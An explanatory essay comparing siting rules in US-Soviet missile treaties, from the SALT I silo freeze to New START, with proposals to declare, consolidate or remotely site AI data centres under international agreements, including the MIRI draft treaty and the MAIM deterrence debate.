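# Agreed siting in missile treaties as a precedent for AI compute

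## What a siting rule is and why missile treaties used them

A siting rule is a treaty provision that limits where weapons or facilities may be, rather than how many there may be. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) included such rules in a series of nuclear arms treaties that began in 1972 and ended with New START, which lapsed in February 2026. One treaty restricted land-based missiles to existing silos. Others confined missile defences to circles of fixed radius, or truck-mounted missiles to small areas listed for the other side. The treaties' numerical limits are far better known, but their value depended on each side being able to check the other's compliance, and much of that checking relied on the siting rules.

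Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence borrow this idea and would confine large AI data centres to declared places. One would put them far from cities. The missile treaties are a natural place to look for evidence on whether this could work, because they are a long record of two rivals agreeing on where dangerous machinery can be placed.

### Why the first treaties counted launchers

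The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in Moscow in May 1972 with two agreements. The ABM Treaty dealt with anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement dealt with offensive weapons, above all the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can fly from one superpower's territory to the other's. Most ICBMs stood in silos, deep shafts that both sheltered and launched them.

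Ideally the negotiators would have limited the missiles themselves, but neither government could have checked such a limit. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), written for the US Congress, explains that an outside observer can see raw materials arriving at a factory and notice a change in work shifts, but cannot tell what the factory makes without watching the product leave or having somebody inside. A finished missile can then be stored out of sight in a shed. Lowenthal attributed SALT I's use of limits on launchers, rather than on missiles or warheads, partly to what the two sides could monitor.

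A silo is much harder to hide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that the American Minuteman silo was about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across, so digging one left some 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside the hole. The work takes special equipment, and governments tend to dig silos in large groups, in a well-defined area away from dense population. Over two months in 2021, several teams of non-government analysts disclosed hundreds of new silos in northern China, using satellite images.

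The negotiators counted launchers and treated each one as a missile. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both arsenals, later made this convention explicit. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the official American commentary (Federation of American Scientists copy), explains that a deployed launcher counts as holding one missile even after its owner has removed the missile. Under this rule, neither side could claim a reduction just by emptying a silo.

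Each state checked compliance without the other side's help, using its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. The State Department's narrative of the talks, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Both 1972 agreements rely on the results of that research. They forbid each party to interfere with the other's technical means, for example by tampering with a satellite in orbit, or to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Morić and Korda write in passing that the SALT agreements also provided for short-notice inspections of declared facilities, but the text of the Interim Agreement has no such provision, and inspectors came later, with the treaties of 1987 and after.

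Remote sensing alone can verify quite a lot when the objects are large. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Morić and Korda report that almost two years later, the US government could still judge with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on any large scale. Small excesses and anything under a roof are harder to detect remotely.

Counting launchers still requires the two sides to agree on a total, a problem the rule about place largely avoided. In Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the parties promise not to start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but the article gives no total. The Department of State (1972), in its letter submitting the agreements to President Nixon, put the American figure at 1,054 and could only estimate the Soviet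 one, at about 1,618 including launchers under active construction. Under a numerical ceiling, the two sides would have had reason to dispute that estimate. Under a freeze it hardly mattered, because an analyst with last month's photographs only had to check whether a new silo was being dug.

A siting rule replaces the question "how many exist?" with "is anything outside the permitted places?" One confirmed sighting outside those places answers the second question, whereas the first requires a complete count. The drawback is that somebody has to search everywhere else, which in the Soviet case was an enormous area.

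The method also had a gap, because one counted launcher might fire more than one missile if spares were nearby. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, were cold-launched, which means they left the silo before their engines ignited, so the silo could be reused. Lowenthal noted that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly crews could reload. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned rapid-reload launchers and added another siting rule, which prohibited storing surplus ICBMs at launch sites. Such provisions reflected a fear of breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a dangerous capability before others can respond. Lowenthal also observed that the further two arsenals shrink, the fewer hidden weapons it takes to upset the balance, which is awkward for supporters of disarmament.

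### Three purposes of a siting rule

A government might want a siting rule to make counting possible, to limit what a system can do, or to reduce the harm if somebody attacks it. The same rule can serve more than one of these purposes, which makes them easy to confuse, but the evidence from the missile treaties is much stronger for some than for others.

Missile treaties usually restricted where missiles could be so that each side could count the other's. The silo freeze is the simplest case. Missiles on trucks were harder to count, so START I assigned them to small restricted areas inside larger deployment areas. It also required each side to tell the other how many delivery vehicles it had and where they were, and to accept short-notice inspections of those data, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) describes. A facility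 reported in this way is a declared facility. Declaring a facility meant telling the other party about it, but not necessarily anyone else. The two governments exchanged the geographic coordinates and site diagrams under a separate agreement, which they classified.

The ABM Treaty limited what missile defences could do by restricting where they could be placed. The two sides wanted each country to stay open to the other's retaliation. They reasoned that effective limits on defence would curb the race in offensive missiles and make nuclear war less likely. A cap on interceptors would have gone some way towards that, but the treaty also fixed two deployment areas for each side, with their centres at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The narrative in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* describes these areas as "so restricted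 and so located" that they could not provide a nationwide defence or become the basis for one. An early-warning radar on the border, facing outwards, gives a government warning of an attack, while a similar radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors. A limit on the number of radars would not have separated these uses, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of national territory, facing outwards.

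The treaties offer almost no support for siting rules as a way to reduce harm. A weapon's location affects who dies if an enemy strikes it, and building silos in sparsely populated areas presumably kept some cities from being next to a target. But governments chose those locations themselves, and none of the six treaties in the table below required them to keep weapons away from people. One of the two areas the ABM Treaty permitted was even centred on the national capital. Moving AI data centres away from cities to reduce harm may still be sensible, but these treaties are not a precedent for it.

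The purposes of siting rules can support each other. Morić and Korda point out that remote silos are also easier to spot. But these purposes can also conflict with the owner's interests, because a rival can use a list of sites both to count weapons and to target them. When President Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, he complained that the Americans wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while still trying to get to its nuclear facilities. Whether or not the complaint was fair, it shows that a party's willingness to be open about its sites depends on how it sees the other side, and can end.

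### The six treaties and their present status

| Treaty | Signature | What the siting rule covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Fixed ICBM launchers: no new construction | Not in force; five-year term from October 1972 |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | Missile defences: two areas per side, later one, plus agreed test ranges | Not in force; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
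| SALT II | June 1979 | Fixed ICBM launchers: no new ones and no relocation | Never in force |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles: listed areas and support sites until their elimination | Not in force; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | July 1991 | Strategic missiles and bombers: listed bases, with restricted areas for road-mobile missiles | Expired in December 2009 |
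| New START | April 2010 | Strategic missiles and bombers: declared bases on national territory | Expired in February 2026 |

Governments can observe a treaty that is not legally in force, or violate one that is. SALT II is an exception among the missile treaties because the US Senate never ratified it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Yet according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, both governments formally observed its major constraints until 1986 and, for practical purposes, continued to do so afterwards.

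New START shows the reverse case. Its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side stayed legally binding until 5 February 2026. But Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia had ended on-site inspections and the required data exchanges by 2023, even while both governments said they were keeping to the limits. The treaty could not be extended again.

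Since New START expired, the United States and Russia have mostly discussed holding negotiations rather than held them. In the week of the expiry, American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed that new negotiations should open quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Russia offered to keep observing the old limits for a time, while the United States wanted a new framework that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the Russian daily Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), found no arms control dialogue under way between the two countries. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that negotiations should have begun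 "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. Accounts differ on whether China still insists that the other two make deep cuts first. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang) reports that it does, but the Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published statement left that condition out. The omission is weak evidence that China has dropped it. None of the six treaties currently binds anyone, so they offer only a historical precedent.

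### What AI compute is

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. It is usually measured against the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. Because newer chips are more powerful, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100.

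A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that supplies these chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. People in the industry usually give its size in megawatts. One H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling. The largest sites in late 2026 use hundreds of megawatts, comparable to the output of a power station.

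The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they process very large amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training a leading model takes many chips working closely together. In inference, they run the model after its parameters are set, for instance to answer a user's question. A single answer takes little computation, but serving millions of users takes a lot. The same chips can usually do both, and the outside of the building need not change when they switch.

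*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, defines large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm both that declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres, hidden ones, or large scattered collections of chips. The search for hidden sites is close to the one satellite analysts faced in 1972. Checking what goes on inside a known site has much less of a parallel in SALT I, since a missile silo has only one use. The paper also ranks verification tools differently from the way the SALT negotiators did. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to measures such as security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and interviews with staff. Many of the technical devices do not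 exist yet.

Could siting rules, then, make AI compute verifiable as they once made missiles countable? The missile cases suggest five conditions that such a rule has to meet:

- The object is visible to the other side.
- The other side can check the list of sites for omissions.
- Place reveals, or limits, what the owner can do with the object.
- The object moves more slowly than inspectors or satellites can respond.
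- Being listed costs the owner little enough to accept.

The silos of 1972 met all five conditions well. They met the last because each side's satellites had already photographed the other's silos, so a freeze revealed very little. A large data centre is visible, but the other four conditions are harder to judge, and the answers depend on whether one is judging the building, the chips in it or the model trained on those chips.

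## What proposals for AI data centres ask for

People who want international rules for AI data centres ask for at least three different things, often without distinguishing them. Some want governments to declare their sites to each other, as START I required for missiles. Some want chip consolidation, which means moving AI chips into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities. Some want large sites to be far from cities.

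A government could meet some of these demands without meeting the others. It could declare a thousand small sites in city centres, or build a single data centre in a desert without declaring it. Declaration and consolidation help inspectors, while remoteness mainly protects civilians if somebody attacks the site, and may lengthen the inspectors' journey.

Two documents from 2025 contain most of the proposals people now discuss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for remote sites. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American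 research organisation. It calls for chips to be declared and consolidated, but deliberately does not ask for remote sites.

### Declaration and consolidation

The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist yet. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and requires approval for runs above 10²². Nobody can count those operations from outside a building, so Article V governs where the chips are.

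Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster". This is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, provided that the chips are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would not exceed this threshold by accident.

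The 16-H100 threshold fits the training limits. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just below the threshold could therefore carry out a run that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

This margin would shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what takes about 430 today. The draft restricts research into better algorithms partly for this reason, and its technical body could also lower the threshold. The silo freeze had no comparable problem, because adding silos required new construction.

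The main obligations in Article V are these:

- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each government brings its covered clusters into declared facilities. It also submits a register of their locations, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between the chips.
- It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- It gives at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, whether at home or abroad. The coalition's technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
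- It keeps the facilities open to physical inspection. As an example of what this could mean, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.
- It treats broken or surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction.

The treatment of broken chips resembles START I's rule for empty launchers, because in both cases a reduction does not count if the other side cannot confirm it.

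Under consolidation, large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, so Article V would mostly require their owners to declare them and admit inspectors. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger facility, but their owners would still use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. The technical body could demand further consolidation if a country's chips were in too many places to monitor.

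The main reason for that power is to save inspectors' time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates on-site inspection as usable now and as having the strongest precedent. It also finds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Having fewer sites reduces the labour but does not make the monitoring continuous.

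Scher and colleagues see consolidation partly as a stopgap. Current chips have limited security features, so inspectors have to find a chip and get to it before they can check what it is doing. Features that would let them monitor chips remotely might take another two to five years to develop, and longer to spread, after which consolidation might be unnecessary. They also considered consolidating in stages, for example with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That would suit a small inspectorate, but it would also give governments more time to hide the smaller clusters.

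The treaties that the draft cites as precedents support declaration better than consolidation. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships. START I included a classified exchange of site data. Governments have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The draft also cites SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I as precedents for the promise not to interfere with national technical means.

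As a precedent for consolidating AI chips, the notes on Article V cite a START I rule that kept ICBMs away from space-launch facilities, and compare it with keeping AI chips apart from other computers. But that rule separated two kinds of object, whereas consolidation gathers one kind into fewer places. START I's restricted areas for truck-mounted missiles would have been a closer match, but the notes do not mention them.

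Most large data centres belong to companies, so the missile treaties, which cover weapons owned by governments, don't show how to bind their owners. For that, Scher and colleagues point to the American law of 1998 that made private firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count private ownership among three reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. The others are that AI is digital, with advances coming from small laboratories and computing clusters, and that it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They suspect that it is too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency without agreed limits. A voluntary exchange of site lists could be one such measure.

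*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) has a narrower scope than the MIRI draft. It covers methods the United States could start using within about a year to enforce its export controls. One group of methods checks whether chips remain in the places or countries that their export licences allow. Such a licence condition is a kind of siting rule, but an exporter imposes it on its customers, and it does not require chips to be consolidated or kept in remote places. Avellar and Grunewald think these methods could also help to monitor future international agreements.

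*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the MIRI draft and points out a limit of any register. Other governments would very likely know about the large clusters, but a cheating state might keep small secret ones. Monitoring the declared chips would not stop researchers at a secret site from finding better algorithms and using them there. A register could therefore cover nearly all of a country's chips and still miss important work.

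### Remoteness

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for data centres as part of a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat will discourage states from trying. The actions they describe escalate from espionage to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres, though they think such strikes are probably unnecessary.

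The paper argues for remote siting in only a few sentences. It says that the nuclear superpowers deliberately placed silos and command facilities far from large populations, and that states should likewise put large AI data centres in remote areas so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. The paper calls this principle "city avoidance" and does not claim that it would help inspectors. Governments chose to site their nuclear facilities this way, and no missile treaty required it.

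*Superintelligence Strategy* treats transparency as a separate measure from placing data centres away from cities. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that inspections let a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely serves consumers. Its model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other parties' territory. It also suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspecting, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complied, so that no human inspector learned the owner's secrets. The paper describes this idea as speculative. The Center for AI Safety's summary, in the AI Safety Newsletter issue of the same name, lists transparency and distance from cities as separate requirements, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics also reported them separately.

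Remoteness could still help with verification, since a large data centre in open country, like a remote silo, is presumably easier to spot. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to saying so when they criticise a different plan, for the US government to build superintelligence in a desert compound. They object that satellites would easily see the compound and that a rival could attack it first. The visibility that weakens a plan for secret dominance would be an advantage for an arms control agreement.

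Scher and colleagues considered a rule on data centres' distance from cities but decided against it. They reasoned that if a government violated the agreement, others could probably shut down its data centres without much collateral damage, and that data centres are already regularly built near cities. They add that the parties to a different agreement might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities.

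Their first reason for remote siting depends on the method of attack. Distance from neighbours matters a great deal if the attack ends in missiles, but little if a saboteur corrupts software or cuts the power. Hendrycks and his co-authors also hope to avoid missiles, so for them remoteness is a precaution in case missiles are used anyway. The disagreement is mostly about whether that precaution is worthwhile.

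The second reason is getting weaker, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counted more than 3,000 operating data centres and more than 1,500 in development. According to the accompanying chart, *In a shift, most planned data centers in the U.S. are in rural areas*, 87 per cent of operating data centres are in urban areas, but 67 per cent of planned ones are in rural areas. These figures include every kind of data centre, and a site that the Census Bureau classes as rural may be a short drive from a city. Still, developers are moving to rural areas without any treaty, and a remoteness rule for new construction would cost them much less than forcing existing sites to move.

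The MIRI draft's suggested limit of 12 hours' travel from an international airport would rule out the most inaccessible places, so it conflicts slightly with a rule that data centres be far from cities. But many places far from any city are within 12 hours of an international airport, so an agreement could include both rules.

### The argument from precedent

Supporters of these proposals often cite the missile treaties, but they do not explain why what worked for missiles should work for chips. The argument seems to be that siting rules made missiles verifiable because missiles and their launchers had certain properties, that AI compute has the same properties, and that siting rules could therefore make AI compute verifiable too. The doubtful step is the claim that AI compute has the same properties, and the five conditions are a way to check it. They are a reconstruction from the treaty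 record. Neither the treaties nor the proposals state them as a test, and others might reasonably divide them differently.

Article V of the MIRI draft depends on all five. On visibility, the draft expects intelligence agencies to know already where the large data centres are. To check the list for omissions, it proposes using satellites, sales records, interviews with technicians and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another party's request. These methods are meant to find smaller clusters that are hard to recognise from above.

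The condition that location should reveal or limit use is harder to meet, because the same building can house permitted and banned work. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and relies on location only for finding them.

The draft tries to use law to make chips slow to move, as missile silos already were. If the owner gives 14 days' notice of a move and inspectors need at most 12 hours to get there from the airport, they can arrive well before the chips leave. An owner who intends to cheat would give no notice, and the other side would have to discover the missing chips at an inspection.

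The last condition is that the drawbacks of being listed are small enough for the owner to accept, which depends partly on the other conditions. Because so little is visible from outside the building, inspectors have to go inside, and the owner risks exposing trade secrets or military work. The owner also gives a rival a list of places to attack.

### A register is also a target list

Iran's strikes in 2026 showed that states will attack data centres. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain suffered damage the same morning. The damage took the facilities offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports drone or missile strikes on all three. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital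 Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out its role in supporting the enemy's military, but Iran was at war and had reasons to claim such a hit.

Later that month, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. American or Israeli forces had reportedly also hit a data centre in Tehran.

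Iran found the sites in the Gulf although no treaty had listed them, so the location of a large commercial data centre alone gives an attacker very little new information. But the MIRI register would also show which sites hold the most chips, what type they are and how they are connected, and an attacker could use this to pick the site whose loss would do the most damage. For a smaller or military cluster, the register might also reveal a location that attackers did not already know.

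*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data-centre clusters to the airfields, silos and support facilities on Cold War target lists, and considers similar targeting plausible, especially of clusters that train or run military AI. It also expects attacks through computer networks and supply chains, and information campaigns that inflame local opposition to the power and water projects that data centres need. Remoteness offers little protection from any of these, and might make a missile strike more tempting because killing fewer civilians would have smaller political consequences for the attacker.

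Missile owners could bear this exposure more easily. Their silos were built to withstand attack, and each superpower aimed for a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked first. Losing some listed silos would not have disarmed either of them, since missile submarines at sea were much harder to find. Data centres lack such protection, and much of their cooling and power equipment stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Consolidation adds to the problem by putting a larger share of the country's chips at each site.

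Proponents reply that this vulnerability is intended. Scher and colleagues list it among the benefits of Article V because consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if a party persists in violating the agreement, easier to disable. The version of their notes on the website If Anyone Builds It uses the word "destroy". Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), want to keep rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other" so that neither side can rush for dominance. If a party tried to harden a project against sabotage and refused to negotiate, they would treat this as confirmation of hostile intent.

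In this reply, Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers limited missile defences in order to stay vulnerable to each other. They propose a similar formal understanding that states will not fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of such a project could alarm a rival. They also doubt that fortification would work. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, they argue, and burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction, push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

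The analogy fits the ABM Treaty's purpose better than its method. The treaty confined defences to named areas, which gave each side something definite to check. An understanding not to fortify data centres does not yet include anything as definite. After the strikes in the Gulf, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. China could see air defences that an owner buys against Iranian drones as preparation for a bid for dominance. Negotiators would need a definition of fortification that separates the two, and I know of no obvious one.

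The reply also works only for governments that accept the theory behind it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two conclusions that people draw from MAIM. The first is a prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the attempt. The second is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly together under that threat, because this is the safest path. An owner who regards a data centre as ordinary infrastructure will want to protect it, so a government has to accept something like the recommendation before it will deliberately leave its own data centres exposed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related objection that MAIM can work only if the key parties already believe in it.

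Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on near-certain retaliation and a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need retaliation because it works by disabling a project in advance, and that deterrence has often worked with vague red lines. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, object that a state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still slow such a state down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection.

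Their more persuasive argument, for an owner deciding whether to list a site, is that a rival that cannot tell a dangerous project from a consumer service might sabotage both. Declaring the site and admitting inspectors could make an attack on it less likely, which would be a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of being listed.

That benefit depends on who reads the list. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and no understanding between Washington and Beijing would have restrained it. Under START I, the two governments dealt with the risk of the list reaching such a state by keeping the coordinates classified. The MIRI register would go to the technical body of a coalition that hopes to include nearly every state. More people would read it, so there would be more chances of a leak, although tight limits on access would help.

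For the largest commercial data centres, the added disadvantage of being listed looks small enough to accept. But the owner of a military cluster that no rival has found would have a strong reason to leave it off the register, because secrecy may be the cluster's best protection.

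## Freezing fixed launchers where they stood: SALT I and SALT II

Under the 1972 freeze on missile silos, each superpower promised to start no new ones after 1 July and watched the other by satellite. This worked without a register of sites. A freeze on new data centres would have the same attraction, because governments could check it from above without admitting inspectors. But a freeze on construction does not prevent changes to what is inside existing buildings, which was already a problem with silos.

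### What the two treaties froze

Article I of the Interim Agreement covers "additional fixed" launchers. The parties settled several details in attached statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. They could finish silos under active construction when they signed on 26 May 1972. They could also build launchers at test ranges for testing and training, provided the number did not rise significantly. Article II barred them from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones.

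The freeze held the United States at 1,054 fixed ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union at about 1,618, by the American estimate. Either government could replace old ICBM launchers with new ones on submarines, up to a total of 710 submarine launchers for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Submarines have no fixed location, so the negotiators had to limit their launchers by number.

The Interim Agreement does not explicitly ban relocating a silo. Article I probably had that effect, because a silo in a new place requires new construction. But a government could have argued that closing one silo and digging another added nothing to the total, and that Article IV allowed the "replacement" of launchers. SALT II removed the doubt. Its Article IV, which appears in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, contains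 separate promises not to build additional fixed launchers and not to relocate existing ones, but the treaty never entered into force. The explicit ban on relocation would have made analysts' work easier, because without it, anyone who saw a new silo would have had to find out whether an old one had closed.

Both agreements also limited how far a government could enlarge a silo. In 1972 the delegations agreed on a maximum increase of 10 to 15 per cent in the silo's existing dimensions, but did not write down whether this meant depth, diameter or both. Because the volume of a cylinder grows with the square of its diameter, making a silo 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent to its volume, while making it 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent. Doing both adds 52 per cent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the agreement did not allow the full increase in both dimensions,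 according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). SALT II capped the increase at 32 per cent of the original internal volume, the most that Nitze's reading would have allowed, and let each party choose how to use it.

### Why satellites could check the freeze

In 1964 the United States offered to freeze the missiles and bombers themselves. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst, testified that the Soviet government rejected the offer, ostensibly because checking it would have required extensive on-site inspection. He thought another reason was that the Soviet Union was behind at the time and did not want to negotiate from weakness. Around 1966 American planners turned from missiles to launchers. Graybeal credited improvements in monitoring with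 making both SALT agreements possible.

Silos were conspicuous, slow to build and fixed in place, so if cloud spoiled one photograph, the next could still show them. The promise not to use deliberate concealment also helped with verification, though it did not require the parties to change their existing construction practices. A government that already did some of its work under cover could continue to do so.

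The United States also caused difficulties here by putting shelters over some of its Minuteman silos. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets made about American compliance.

Satellites could also follow the removal of launchers in some detail. Under procedures that took effect in July 1974, a government had four months to dismantle an old launcher after the submarine replacing it began sea trials. The dismantling had to be thorough enough that restoring the launcher would take at least as long as building a new one. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted that they had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. They should have finished 67 by early October that year, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*. American analysts judged that at least 39 were fully dismantled and that work on another 20 was essentially complete,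 except for some equipment that crews had not removed. Graybeal thought the analysts had better uses for their time than studying nearly dismantled launch sites.

### The gap for mobile missiles

The word "fixed" in Article I left out missiles that could move by road or rail. The American delegation had wanted an explicit ban on mobile ICBM launchers, but dropped this demand six days before the signing so that the two sides could reach an agreement. Instead it announced that the United States would consider deploying mobile launchers "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet delegation did not make the same commitment.

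Graybeal told the senators that such unilateral statements bound nobody, and that they should not take Soviet silence as consent. The Soviet Union later tested an ICBM suited to mobile use, the SS-16. Graybeal thought the American statement might have discouraged its deployment, but was not sure. Senator John Glenn asked whether any SS-16s were already deployed, but officials removed the CIA witness's answer from the published transcript. Glenn then cited a press report that 40 were deployed.

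The SS-20 made the line between intermediate-range missiles and ICBMs harder to police. It was a mobile intermediate-range missile, so the freeze did not cover it, but it used two of the SS-16's rocket stages. The Heritage Foundation warned that a lighter payload or an additional stage could give it intercontinental range. A temporary protocol to SALT II would have banned deploying mobile ICBM launchers and flight-testing ICBMs from them. START I later allowed mobile ICBMs, but only within bounded areas.

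### The dispute over launch control silos

In 1973, American analysts found about 150 new silos under construction at Soviet missile fields along the Trans-Siberian railway. If the silos were for ICBMs, the Soviet Union was violating Article I on a large scale, soon after agreeing to it. The new silos differed in design from the existing ones, but not enough to be reassuring. The Heritage Foundation says analysts reportedly noticed their cylindrical shape, doors that could blow away, and suspension equipment like a launcher's.

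Soviet officials explained that they were building hardened launch control facilities, which shelter the crews and equipment that fire the missiles in other silos. A control facility is not a launcher, so Article I would not apply to it.

The two governments had set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to settle such questions. Graybeal was its American commissioner from 1973 to 1976. On the American side, the intelligence agencies supplied the evidence, an interagency group considered it, and the President decided whether to raise it with the other side. This took time, and although analysts had found the silos in 1973, the United States did not raise compliance questions until early 1975, at a special session it had requested. Graybeal ranked the silos second in importance among the eight American complaints, behind the possible testing of an air-defence radar for use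 against missiles.

The commission met privately in Geneva. Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, believed that privacy made the exchanges more candid, because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous sighting before outsiders declared that the agreements were failing. But Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the American public heard specific accusations of cheating and only general assurances in reply.

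After further discussions in 1975 and 1976 and a review of the intelligence, the United States concluded that the silos were being used as launch control facilities, as Soviet officials had claimed, and closed the matter early in 1977. By then, more than four years of the agreement's five-year term had passed.

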